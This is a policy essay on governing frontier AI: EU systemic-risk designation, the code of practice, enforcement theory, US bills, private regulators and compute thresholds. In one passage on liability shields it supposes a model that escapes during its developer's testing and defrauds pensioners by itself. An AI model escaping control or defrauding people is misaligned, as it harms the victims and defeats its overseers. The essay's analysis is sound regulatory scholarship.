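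Safety tests can be expensive, so this proposal has stages too. Every general-purpose model would first take inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Targeted safety tests would follow for models that did well enough on the capability tests, showed warning signs, or were intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis.

This saves money but weakens the second trigger, which is meant to catch models that are dangerous despite modest general ability. A model might do poorly in mathematics and programming but give unusually good advice on growing a pathogen. If its developer sold it as an ordinary chatbot, the first stage would probably let it through. A short biology test at that stage might solve the problem, if a cheap and reliable one existed.

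Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks. Tests of cyberattack skills are fairly advanced, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover very narrow problems, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

AI Luminate, a broader set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, measures how well models resist prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal help. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. A regulator that treated such a failure rate as proof of systemic risk might put many ordinary models in the systemic-risk class. A developer can also lower the rate by training its model to refuse, without removing the dangerous knowledge. The European Commission considers that safety measures do not generally take a model out of that class, so a good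 result on such a test should not be enough for an exemption.

### Limits on the Commission's power

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament and the Council to give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law. They must settle the essential elements themselves, and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power they delegate.

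The AI Act probably respects this limit. The legislature decided that the strictest duties should apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, or an equivalent impact, and let the Commission update the threshold and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. Replacing one measure of capability with a better one looks like a technical change. Using the same power to cover models because they consume a lot of electricity would be a new political choice.

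The Commission must also use the right kind of legal act, as it learned in two cases about the Digital Services Act. Under that law, it charges the largest online platforms an annual supervision fee in proportion to their average monthly users. The law required the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating the fee in a delegated act, but the one it adopted only listed possible sources of information for counting users. The Commission put the counting method itself, which used data from two outside firms, in an annex to each fee decision.

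In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the fee decisions for Meta's Facebook and Instagram and for TikTok (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, press release, 2025). In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and that it had good reason to doubt whether the platforms' own figures were consistent. But the method was an essential part of calculating the fee and applied to every platform, so it belonged in a delegated act, to which Parliament or the Council could have objected.

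The companies still had to pay a fee for 2023, so the court kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrected the error, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta, TikTok facing EU Commission appeal against supervisory fee court ruling* that TikTok faced an appeal too.

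Its reasoning would matter if the Commission adopted a capability formula. The Commission could probably cite benchmark results when designating a single model, because the Act lists them among the criteria. But if it attached the same formula and reference model to every designation, a company could argue that the Commission had again put a general method in the wrong document. That argument might fail, because the two laws word the Commission's powers differently.

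Using a delegated act would make six-monthly updates difficult. Parliament and the Council can take up to six months to object, so a new reference model might take effect just as the next one was due. The Commission similarly argued in the TikTok case that it might have to update a very detailed method every year. The General Court was not persuaded, but it required only "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method. The Commission might therefore be able to put the formula and the rules for choosing a reference model in a delegated act, then apply those rules every six months without adopting a new act.

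There seems to be no official record of the Commission designating any model below 10^25 FLOP. Some websites say it has, but cite no decision. The Commission's FAQ, as it stood in April 2026, explained the power and noted that a model's autonomy or use of tools could be decisive, but mentioned no model designated this way. That does not prove there has been none, and the Commission may have acted since. But it must publish a list of systemic-risk models, so any designation should appear there. Until one does, supporters of this power cannot cite a case where the Commission used it to designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

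### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to give a federal regulator far more discretion than any American state has. The news site Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

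Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could still block a model it considered dangerous. Its judgement would therefore matter most at the end of the process, and a company might have few federal requirements to check its model against beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is slow or unsure, the company has to wait. If the regulator only had the power to block releases, the company could release the model unless officials acted in time. Licensing therefore protects the public better when the regulator misses a danger, but it costs companies much more when the regulator is understaffed.

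The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as Schuett and colleagues suggested. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under its broadest power, the government could require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To use that power, officials would have to judge how quickly the technology can safely advance, as well as whether a particular model is safe. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and by then the regulator might face models quite different from those the drafters had in mind.

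## The cases for and against codes written with industry

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but the evaluators would still need the companies' engineers to explain how the models work and what has gone wrong with them before. A code of practice draws on the same engineers earlier, during the drafting of the detailed rules. The danger is that companies will use the opportunity to make the rules easier for themselves.

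### Knowledge and speed

Much of the EU's code originated in AI companies' own policies. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, point out that the code's central requirement, a safety framework, mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written. The experts who drafted the code made this requirement more specific, for example by requiring each company to define its risk thresholds in advance. Without the companies' policies to build on, officials would probably have taken longer and might have prescribed methods that no developer used.

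The experts needed a little over nine months. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre brief, the European standards bodies may take up to three years to write technical standards under the AI Act.

Revising a code should also be quicker than amending a statute, but the EU's process is not especially fast. The AI Office has promised a review at least every two years, and the European Commission says it will invite signatories to sign each updated version, so a company that dislikes a stricter one can decline. The drafters tried to avoid these problems by referring to things that change without a new draft, such as incident databases and the state of the art in risk management. A signatory's duties can then become more demanding while the wording stays the same, which helps keep the code current but makes it harder for companies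 to plan.

### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator that relies on companies' cooperation needs a way to deal with those that stop cooperating. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed the best-known approach, *tit-for-tat*, in which the regulator cooperates with a company that cooperates, punishes one that doesn't, and forgives it when it starts complying again.

Their *enforcement pyramid* arranges a regulator's options by severity. In their example, the wide base is persuasion, which makes up most of the regulator's enforcement work. The levels above it are, in order, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the company resists.

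The middle layers matter because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic can rarely use it. Suppose, with invented figures, that proper testing would cost Alder €3 million and that the Commission's only sanction was to ban the model, which would cost Alder €200 million in sales. If Alder thinks there is a 1% chance of a ban for skimping on tests, its expected loss is €2 million, so skimping is cheaper than testing. A €5 million fine would deter Alder more if it thought the Commission was much likelier to use it. At a 70% chance, the expected loss is €3.5 million, which is more than the cost of testing.

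A regulator's severest sanctions still matter, even if it rarely uses them. In an Australian study of 96 regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group they called "benign big guns", which had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting regulator could shut down a television station, but both mostly got their way by expressing displeasure. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that the more severe a regulator's ultimate sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion. However, the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it showed only that great powers and gentle methods often went together.

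Cooperation also gives regulators information. Braithwaite saw coal-mine safety directors take inspectors aside to tell them about hazards that head office had called too expensive to fix, because they wanted the inspectors to insist on fixing them. An AI company's safety researchers may sometimes be in the same position, and they are more likely to talk to an official who seems reasonable, provided that the official can make the company act.

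### Applying the pyramid to AI

The EU's powers over general-purpose models fit the pyramid well. From the base upwards, the Commission can:

- hold technical compliance dialogues with the provider;
- send a formal request for information;
- evaluate the model itself;
- request corrective measures;
- fine the provider;
- have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The Act does not require the Commission to take these steps in order, but the Commission seems to have started with the mildest. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

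California's enforcement pyramid is much shorter than the Commission's. Officials there have few options between talking to a company and suing it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. South Korea's maximum is roughly $20,000, though an order to stop may hurt a company more. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, officials in both places will find it harder to persuade companies than the Commission does.

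Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries, which starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules and automatic punishment. The second layer, *enforced self-regulation*, is the closest to current AI law. Each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the state enforces them if the company does not. California has company-written rules and state enforcement, but nobody approves a company's framework. The EU has only the company-written rules, although the AI Office sees each signatory's framework. The Commission can move the whole industry up a layer by writing binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

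The pyramid's tit-for-tat approach assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other repeatedly, which fits AI badly. A nursing home that fails an inspection can do better at the next one, and the harm in the meantime is usually limited. If a company openly releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, the regulator can punish the company afterwards but cannot get the model back. For such dangers, the Commission has to be willing to skip the pyramid's lower layers. Its new power to order interim measures may allow this, if the courts accept it.

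### How the experts drafted the EU code

The AI Office organised the drafting but did not write the text itself. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it. The experts included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as Markus Anderljung and Rishi Bommasani, who each helped write papers used in earlier sections. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the selection criteria included having no financial interests.

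About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. An initial consultation drew 427 submissions, and the process formally began on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and received 354 submissions on the first and 336 on the second. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's target date of 2 May.

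The most contentious part was the list of risks that companies had to assess. Torchio and Goodger recount that the first draft named six systemic risks and the second split the list in two. Companies had to assess risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight, while threats to fundamental rights, infrastructure and public security became "additional risks for consideration". Critics objected that this made assessing the risk of large-scale discrimination optional, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The third draft weakened the second list further by renaming it "other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks".

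Torchio and Goodger welcome the final text for dropping this hierarchy, but much of it survives in practice. Harm to fundamental rights is not among the four risks that signatories must always assess. They must look for it, along with other risks, but they decide whether it is systemic. A company that concluded that discrimination was not a systemic risk would not have to do anything more about it. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add discrimination to the four.

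The code's final text kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with exceptions. One exempts models similar to a safe predecessor. Torchio and Goodger expect this exception to matter little, because companies want each new model to look different from the last. That seems optimistic, since a company can advertise a model as a great advance and still tell the AI Office that it is no more dangerous than its predecessor.

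The final code dropped protection for whistleblowers and only refers to the EU's existing directive on the subject, which Soder and Prović think would probably not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. On Ayres and Braithwaite's theory this was a serious omission, because these employees are the people the regulator most needs to hear from. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool, which gives employees somewhere to report but does not by itself protect their jobs.

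### The incentive to sign

A company that compares the two options faces roughly the following choice.

| | If it signs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it complies | It follows the code's measures | It reports its own measures to the AI Office and explains why they are enough |
| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the code | It may get more requests for information and for access to its models |
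| Fines | The Commission must take its commitments into account | It has no such commitments to point to |
| Freedom of method | It accepts the code's deadlines, compulsory risks and rules on outside evaluation | It can choose other methods that satisfy the Act |
| Influence | It can work with the AI Office on how to apply the code, through a taskforce of signatories | It has no equivalent forum |
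| Changing its mind | It can withdraw at any time | It can sign at any time |

Signatories also benefited in the first year because the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith if they needed time to put every measure in place. That mattered to companies that had to improve their cybersecurity, for example, because the code appeared only three weeks before the Act's duties began to apply.

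Signing probably took little extra work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since each already had a safety framework. A company without one would have more to do. Refusing to sign still leaves work to do, because the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. Alder would have to study the code closely even if it never signed.

Signatories also gain little from the promise of lighter supervision if the AI Office has too few staff to send many requests to anyone. Torchio and Goodger urged the Office to recruit more technical experts, and compared it with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported an expectation of smaller fines for signatories, but no company can know how much smaller until the Commission has fined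 somebody.

### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, so the fall was not due to the largest developers withdrawing. At least one small company, Accexible, was no longer listed, and the Commission gives no reason. Many of the 21 are unlikely to have a systemic-risk model, so only the transparency and copyright chapters affect them much. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

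xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As Shah reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

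Meta refused the code altogether. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, as saying on 18 July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan added that the code would hold back AI development in Europe and hurt European companies that build on frontier models. According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch and Siemens, asked the Commission to "stop the clock".

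Meta was still absent from the list in September 2026 and seems not to have announced since then that it will sign. That same month, both Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of American self-regulation. The accord also asks for outside auditors, so Meta evidently does not object in principle to making such promises. But the accord has no regulator that could use the promises as a benchmark.

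### Does the code go further than the Act?

Kaplan did not name the measures that exceed the Act, but candidates include the code's provisions for outside evaluators, its ten-day deadline for reporting a death and its duty to hold back a model whose risks the company finds unacceptable. Article 55 mentions none of these, though the legislature could have included them. The code is voluntary, but that does not fully answer the complaint, because the Commission uses it to judge companies that refuse to sign. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

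The Commission's defenders can reply that Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects "the state of the art" and reporting "without undue delay", and somebody has to decide what those phrases mean. A ten-day reporting deadline is one reasonable reading, and a company can defend a different one. Meta's refusal also shows that a large company can turn the code down. Any extra questions or legal fees Meta has faced so far as a result are not public.

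xAI's choice weakens the complaint as it applies to safety. The company accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and rejected the two short ones that apply to every provider. Its quarrel was largely with copyright, where rightholders attack the code from the other side. Torchio and Goodger think the copyright measures are too narrow, because they mainly cover data that companies collect by crawling the web and leave out other sources, such as what users post on a company's own platforms.

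### The charge of industry capture

*Capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of the code make this charge in two forms, the first of which concerns access. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in April 2025 that industry had enjoyed privileged access to the Commission and to dedicated workshops. According to Torchio and Goodger, experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became much less open from about the third draft onwards, while the US administration was also pressing for changes. The whistleblower provisions disappeared during those months.

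For legislators there is a constitutional side to this as well. Parliament and the Council wrote fundamental rights into the definition of systemic risk. Thirteen people whom nobody elected then drafted a text that made those rights a secondary concern, and EU law has no rules on how to draft such a code. (It does regulate how standards bodies work.)

But companies did not get everything they wanted. The final code kept outside evaluation and public summaries of companies' safety work, despite industry's strong opposition to strict measures. Private workshops are also hard to avoid if the purpose is to learn what only the companies know. Excluding companies would not necessarily have made the result more legitimate, since the traditional standards bodies allow little public input and charge fees that keep small organisations out. Despite their criticism, Torchio and Goodger call the final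 code an acceptable compromise.

The other form of the charge is harder to answer, because it would hold even if the drafting had been perfectly fair. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define what compliance means. They decide what counts as "safe", which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. The code does require signatories to define and justify their risk tiers, so the AI Office sees some of this reasoning. But each company explains itself in its own terms, which makes comparison difficult. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would expose such choices without dictating them.

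Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, that money will capture regulation unless a third party takes part. Ayres and Braithwaite called such participation *tripartism* and wanted citizens' groups to have a real role in supervision. The EU included such groups in drafting its code, but since July 2025 the AI Office has held its regular discussions with the signatories, in a taskforce that does not seem to include outsiders. The EU could involve outsiders again by giving independent researchers or consumer groups access to the model reports under a duty of confidentiality.

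### Private regulators and a liability shield

A third group of critics wants neither a government regulator nor a government-sponsored code. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a market in private regulators. Dean Ball also co-wrote the proposal, described earlier, to base coverage on how much companies spend on AI.

A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that are technically competent and independent of industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose a body, adopt its standards and submit to an annual audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for compensation under tort law. This protection is called a *safe harbour*.

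Suppose Alder is certified and sells access to its model, and a customer uses the model to defraud pensioners. The pensioners could sue the customer but not Alder. They could still sue Alder if the model had escaped during Alder's own testing and committed the fraud by itself, or if Alder had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests possible limits, such as ending the protection for incidents that cause more than $500 million in damage.

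Part of Ball's case against a single government regulator is that it too could be captured, and not only by AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. He also argues that governments are slow to adopt new technology and often underfund the agencies they create. His example is the American bureau that enforces export controls on chips, which has old computer systems and too little money despite support from both parties. Several private bodies, by contrast, could try different methods, and developers could leave one that became needlessly burdensome.

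Developers could also leave a regulator that became too strict, which could lead to a race to the bottom. To prevent this, Ball's proposal lets the commission revoke the licence of a regulator that ignores a developer's failings. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose protection, so careful companies should not want to share a regulator with careless ones.

Ayres and Braithwaite's argument about drastic sanctions applies here. If half the leading developers used the same private body, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. A commission would hesitate to do that, and the developers would know it. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct, but the proposal gives the commission few ways to respond to anything less serious. The power to fine private bodies or put them on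 probation would give it milder sanctions.

The shield would also deny some victims compensation. Ball argues that nobody can sue the telephone company over a fraudster's calls, and that courts would make expensive and unpredictable rules for a technology they don't understand. By the figures Ball cites, only about half the compensation in tort cases reaches the victims. But the pensioners in the example would get nothing from Alder, even if its private regulator had missed carelessness by Alder that fell short of gross negligence. Ball's milder alternative is to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims rebut that presumption. This would avoid the worst of the harm to victims, though Ball concedes that it might persuade fewer companies to join.

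## Does training compute still identify the riskiest models?

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed had crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate was speculative.

There seems to be no comparable count for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that developers announced about two models above 10^25 each month in 2024. If they merely kept up that pace, the total would now be close to 70. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure ranged from about ten in its conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one.

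Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, instead estimated how much computing power would be available for AI, then divided the training share among models of different sizes according to past trends. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. Epoch's median forecast is 235 models above 10^26 by 2030. Steady growth towards that number would give roughly 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range.

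Both forecasts could be too high. Epoch assumed that the number of notable new models would grow by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that releases fell in every major region in 2025. Delayed reporting may explain some of that fall, and fewer releases could still include more large models.

Companies rarely publish their training compute, so most of these figures are estimates. Epoch rated nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, when the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, incorrectly placing the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

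The largest training runs are now far above both thresholds. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU's threshold. An informal forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 for the leading models of 2026. Yet Epoch's 33 models also include GPT-4, released in March 2023, so a threshold meant to indicate the most advanced models now covers several generations.

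### Finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models

*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla (2025), is the fullest technical study of the EU's threshold. It is another of the six studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Heim also co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute as a first filter.

The study finds that the link between compute and capability has weakened. In data on 231 language models, pre-training compute still predicts loss well, but it predicts average performance across many tasks less well and performance on a single task unreliably. As Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued, later training and longer computation during use now contribute more, so two models with the same pre-training can differ more in capability than before.

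Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before release, but they argue that regulators should use a threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and then examine those. They argue against using it to track a fixed level of ability, because the threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improve, which would bring in many old models.

Part of the reason is staffing. The study's forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to plan with, and no regulator could properly evaluate as many models as the upper end implies.

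The study therefore recommends raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. Compute for the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year, roughly doubling every six months, so a new threshold should allow for the growth expected before the next review. Regulators could also publish a projected range to help companies plan. Elsewhere the study leans towards continuous assessment by permanent expert staff, which would allow faster responses but give companies less warning.

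These recommendations are compatible only briefly. When the study came out, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered about two of the models on Epoch's list, far fewer than 10 to 20. Under Epoch's median forecast, it would cover about the right number during 2026 and too many by early 2027. If the Commission adopted 10^26 now, the figure might need replacing soon after it took effect.

An automatic threshold of the kind Heim and Koessler mentioned, set at a tenth of the largest training run, would stay useful longer. According to Epoch AI, only about three notable models came within a factor of ten of the largest run in a typical year since 2010, and its median forecast for 2030 is 11. But the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 5 × 10^25 based on Grok 4's compute, but 1.3 × 10^26 based on the forum's guess for 2026.

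### Two ways to count

The study also compares the two methods of measuring compute, one based on parameters and training tokens and the other on chips and hours. In 23 cases where developers had published enough detail to use both, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers choose their method, so their choice could decide whether a model near the threshold is in the class.

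The hardware method counts all computation on the company's own chips, whatever the training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. But it cannot easily separate one technique's share from another's, and it misses work done on other companies' machines, such as calls to a rival's model. The parameter method can assign operations to each technique, but outsiders can check the count only if they have details of the architecture and data that developers prefer to keep secret.

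Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method overall, but would require providers to report both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Suppose Alder's parameter estimate were 9 × 10^24 and its hardware estimate 1.26 × 10^25. The geometric mean would be about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold. A large gap between the figures would also give the regulator a reason to ask questions.

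### Why an accurate count can still mislead

Regulators can misjudge a model even if they count its training compute perfectly. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Yet they had two of the three highest scores in Hobbhahn and colleagues' capability ranking. Such mismatches have five main causes, which do not all suggest the same correction.

**Algorithmic progress** lets developers reach the same abilities with less compute. DeepSeek trained its V2 model with about 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10^24 from the model's benchmark scores. Some of that difference may be error in Epoch's method. Nobody has a precise figure for progress at the frontier, because repeating the largest runs with older techniques would cost too much.

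This is a reason to lower the threshold if the law is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. If the law is meant to cover only the leading models, the threshold has to rise, because developers have tended to use what they save to train even larger models.

**Reasoning at the time of use** improves a model's answers without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before it replies. Capacity for such work is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

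Erben and colleagues leave the computation a model uses to answer out of the threshold because it happens after the developer has finished the model. That makes sense when a customer pays for longer answers, but it is less convincing when the developer trained the model to reason at length and sells it for that purpose. A lower threshold would catch some small reasoning models, but it would also catch many weaker models that gain little from extra time, and a capability test would separate the two groups better.

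**Distillation** transfers abilities from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Suppose a developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B supplies its predictions for every token as a guide. Training the student takes 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

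2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The study would count both, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. It would not count the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta spent on training the teacher. If the teacher instead wrote ordinary text that other developers could reuse, the study would count only the student's own 2.4 × 10^24, so the same transfer of ability could fall below the threshold.

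Distillation is a reason to lower the threshold or to add a separate rule for distilled models. New York's original RAISE Act had such a rule, but, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the March 2026 amendments removed it.

**Synthetic data**, training material written by another model, can greatly improve a small model at a particular skill. The study cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 45% on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. Further training on high-quality synthetic examples, using about 2% as much compute as the original training, raised its score to 68%. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Small models trained this way still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across many subjects, so the result is stronger evidence about narrow skills than about general capability.

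Such gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the compute used to make the data can be a reason to raise it. One developer might generate ten answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps the best. The second uses ten times the compute to make one training example that may be only slightly better. Partly for this reason, the study proposes excluding the compute used to make general-purpose synthetic data, although the Act's preamble and the Commission's guidelines generally count it.

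**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by rewarding good results. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's total compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training, which improved the model's reasoning out of proportion to the compute used. The study estimates that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B had used only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. The study's writers admit that they would probably not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

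A developer can thus make an existing model much more capable while adding little to its training compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But reinforcement learning can also require a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself, and choosing each move took about 500 times as much computation as learning from it. If developers of language models use similar methods heavily, their training compute will rise, and the increase will count toward any threshold that includes all training.

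The study warns that compute thresholds would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and relied on inexpensive improvements to old ones. It found no sign of this in 2025, but public evidence since then is harder to interpret. The largest run on Epoch's public record was 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, released in February 2025, and rose only to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest in September 2026. At the usual growth of about fivefold a year, the record should have risen more than tenfold. Companies may be disclosing less, and the forum's guess of 1.3 × 10^27, if right, would explain part of the gap.

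The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that compute thresholds can miss small but capable models. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold does not have to catch these models, because the Commission can designate them. That is a good legal answer, but the Commission does not seem to have used the power yet.

### ESM3

None of these corrections would cover a specialised model such as ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale built to design proteins. A user gives it part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and it predicts the rest. Scientists can use it to work on vaccines and treatments, but critics worry that it could help someone design a biological weapon.

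In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps from an attacker's first intention to the release of a pathogen. They judged that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing, building and weaponizing the agent, and learning from tests. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, so its developer cannot control who uses it. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through a service with safety filters.

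But ESM3 falls outside the EU's systemic-risk class for two reasons. The first is that the class covers only *general-purpose* models. The Act requires these to have "significant generality" but doesn't define it. Its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should qualify, so even the smallest ESM3 might. The Commission's guidelines, however, use two criteria, which are that the model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and that it can generate language. Their explanation suggests they mean human language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins.

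The second is the threshold of 10^25. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. That figure looks wrong for this version. With the 771 billion tokens they report, the usual formula gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would reach it in between two and three passes through its data. The small, freely available model would have needed about 165 passes. If so, the small model's training compute is about 1,500 times below the EU's threshold and also below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23.

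This makes the case against relying on compute stronger than Qureshi and colleagues present it. A general threshold low enough to cover the open version of ESM3 would also cover a huge number of harmless models. A separate threshold for biology would help only partly. The threshold of 10^23 operations in President Biden's revoked executive order would have covered the largest version of ESM3 but not the open one.

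Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model and revise its guidelines to match. The Act's designation criteria give some support for this, since they mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues also discuss amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose, and using other laws, such as export controls or the proposed EU Biotech Act.

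Researchers disagree about how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on its documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid detection, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. ESM3 is therefore good evidence that the EU's tests can miss a whole type of model, but weaker evidence that they have already missed one of the riskiest.

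### Where the Commission's review stands

The Commission has known about the threshold's problems since at least early 2025. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that large numbers of models had probably crossed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The first is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should add benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

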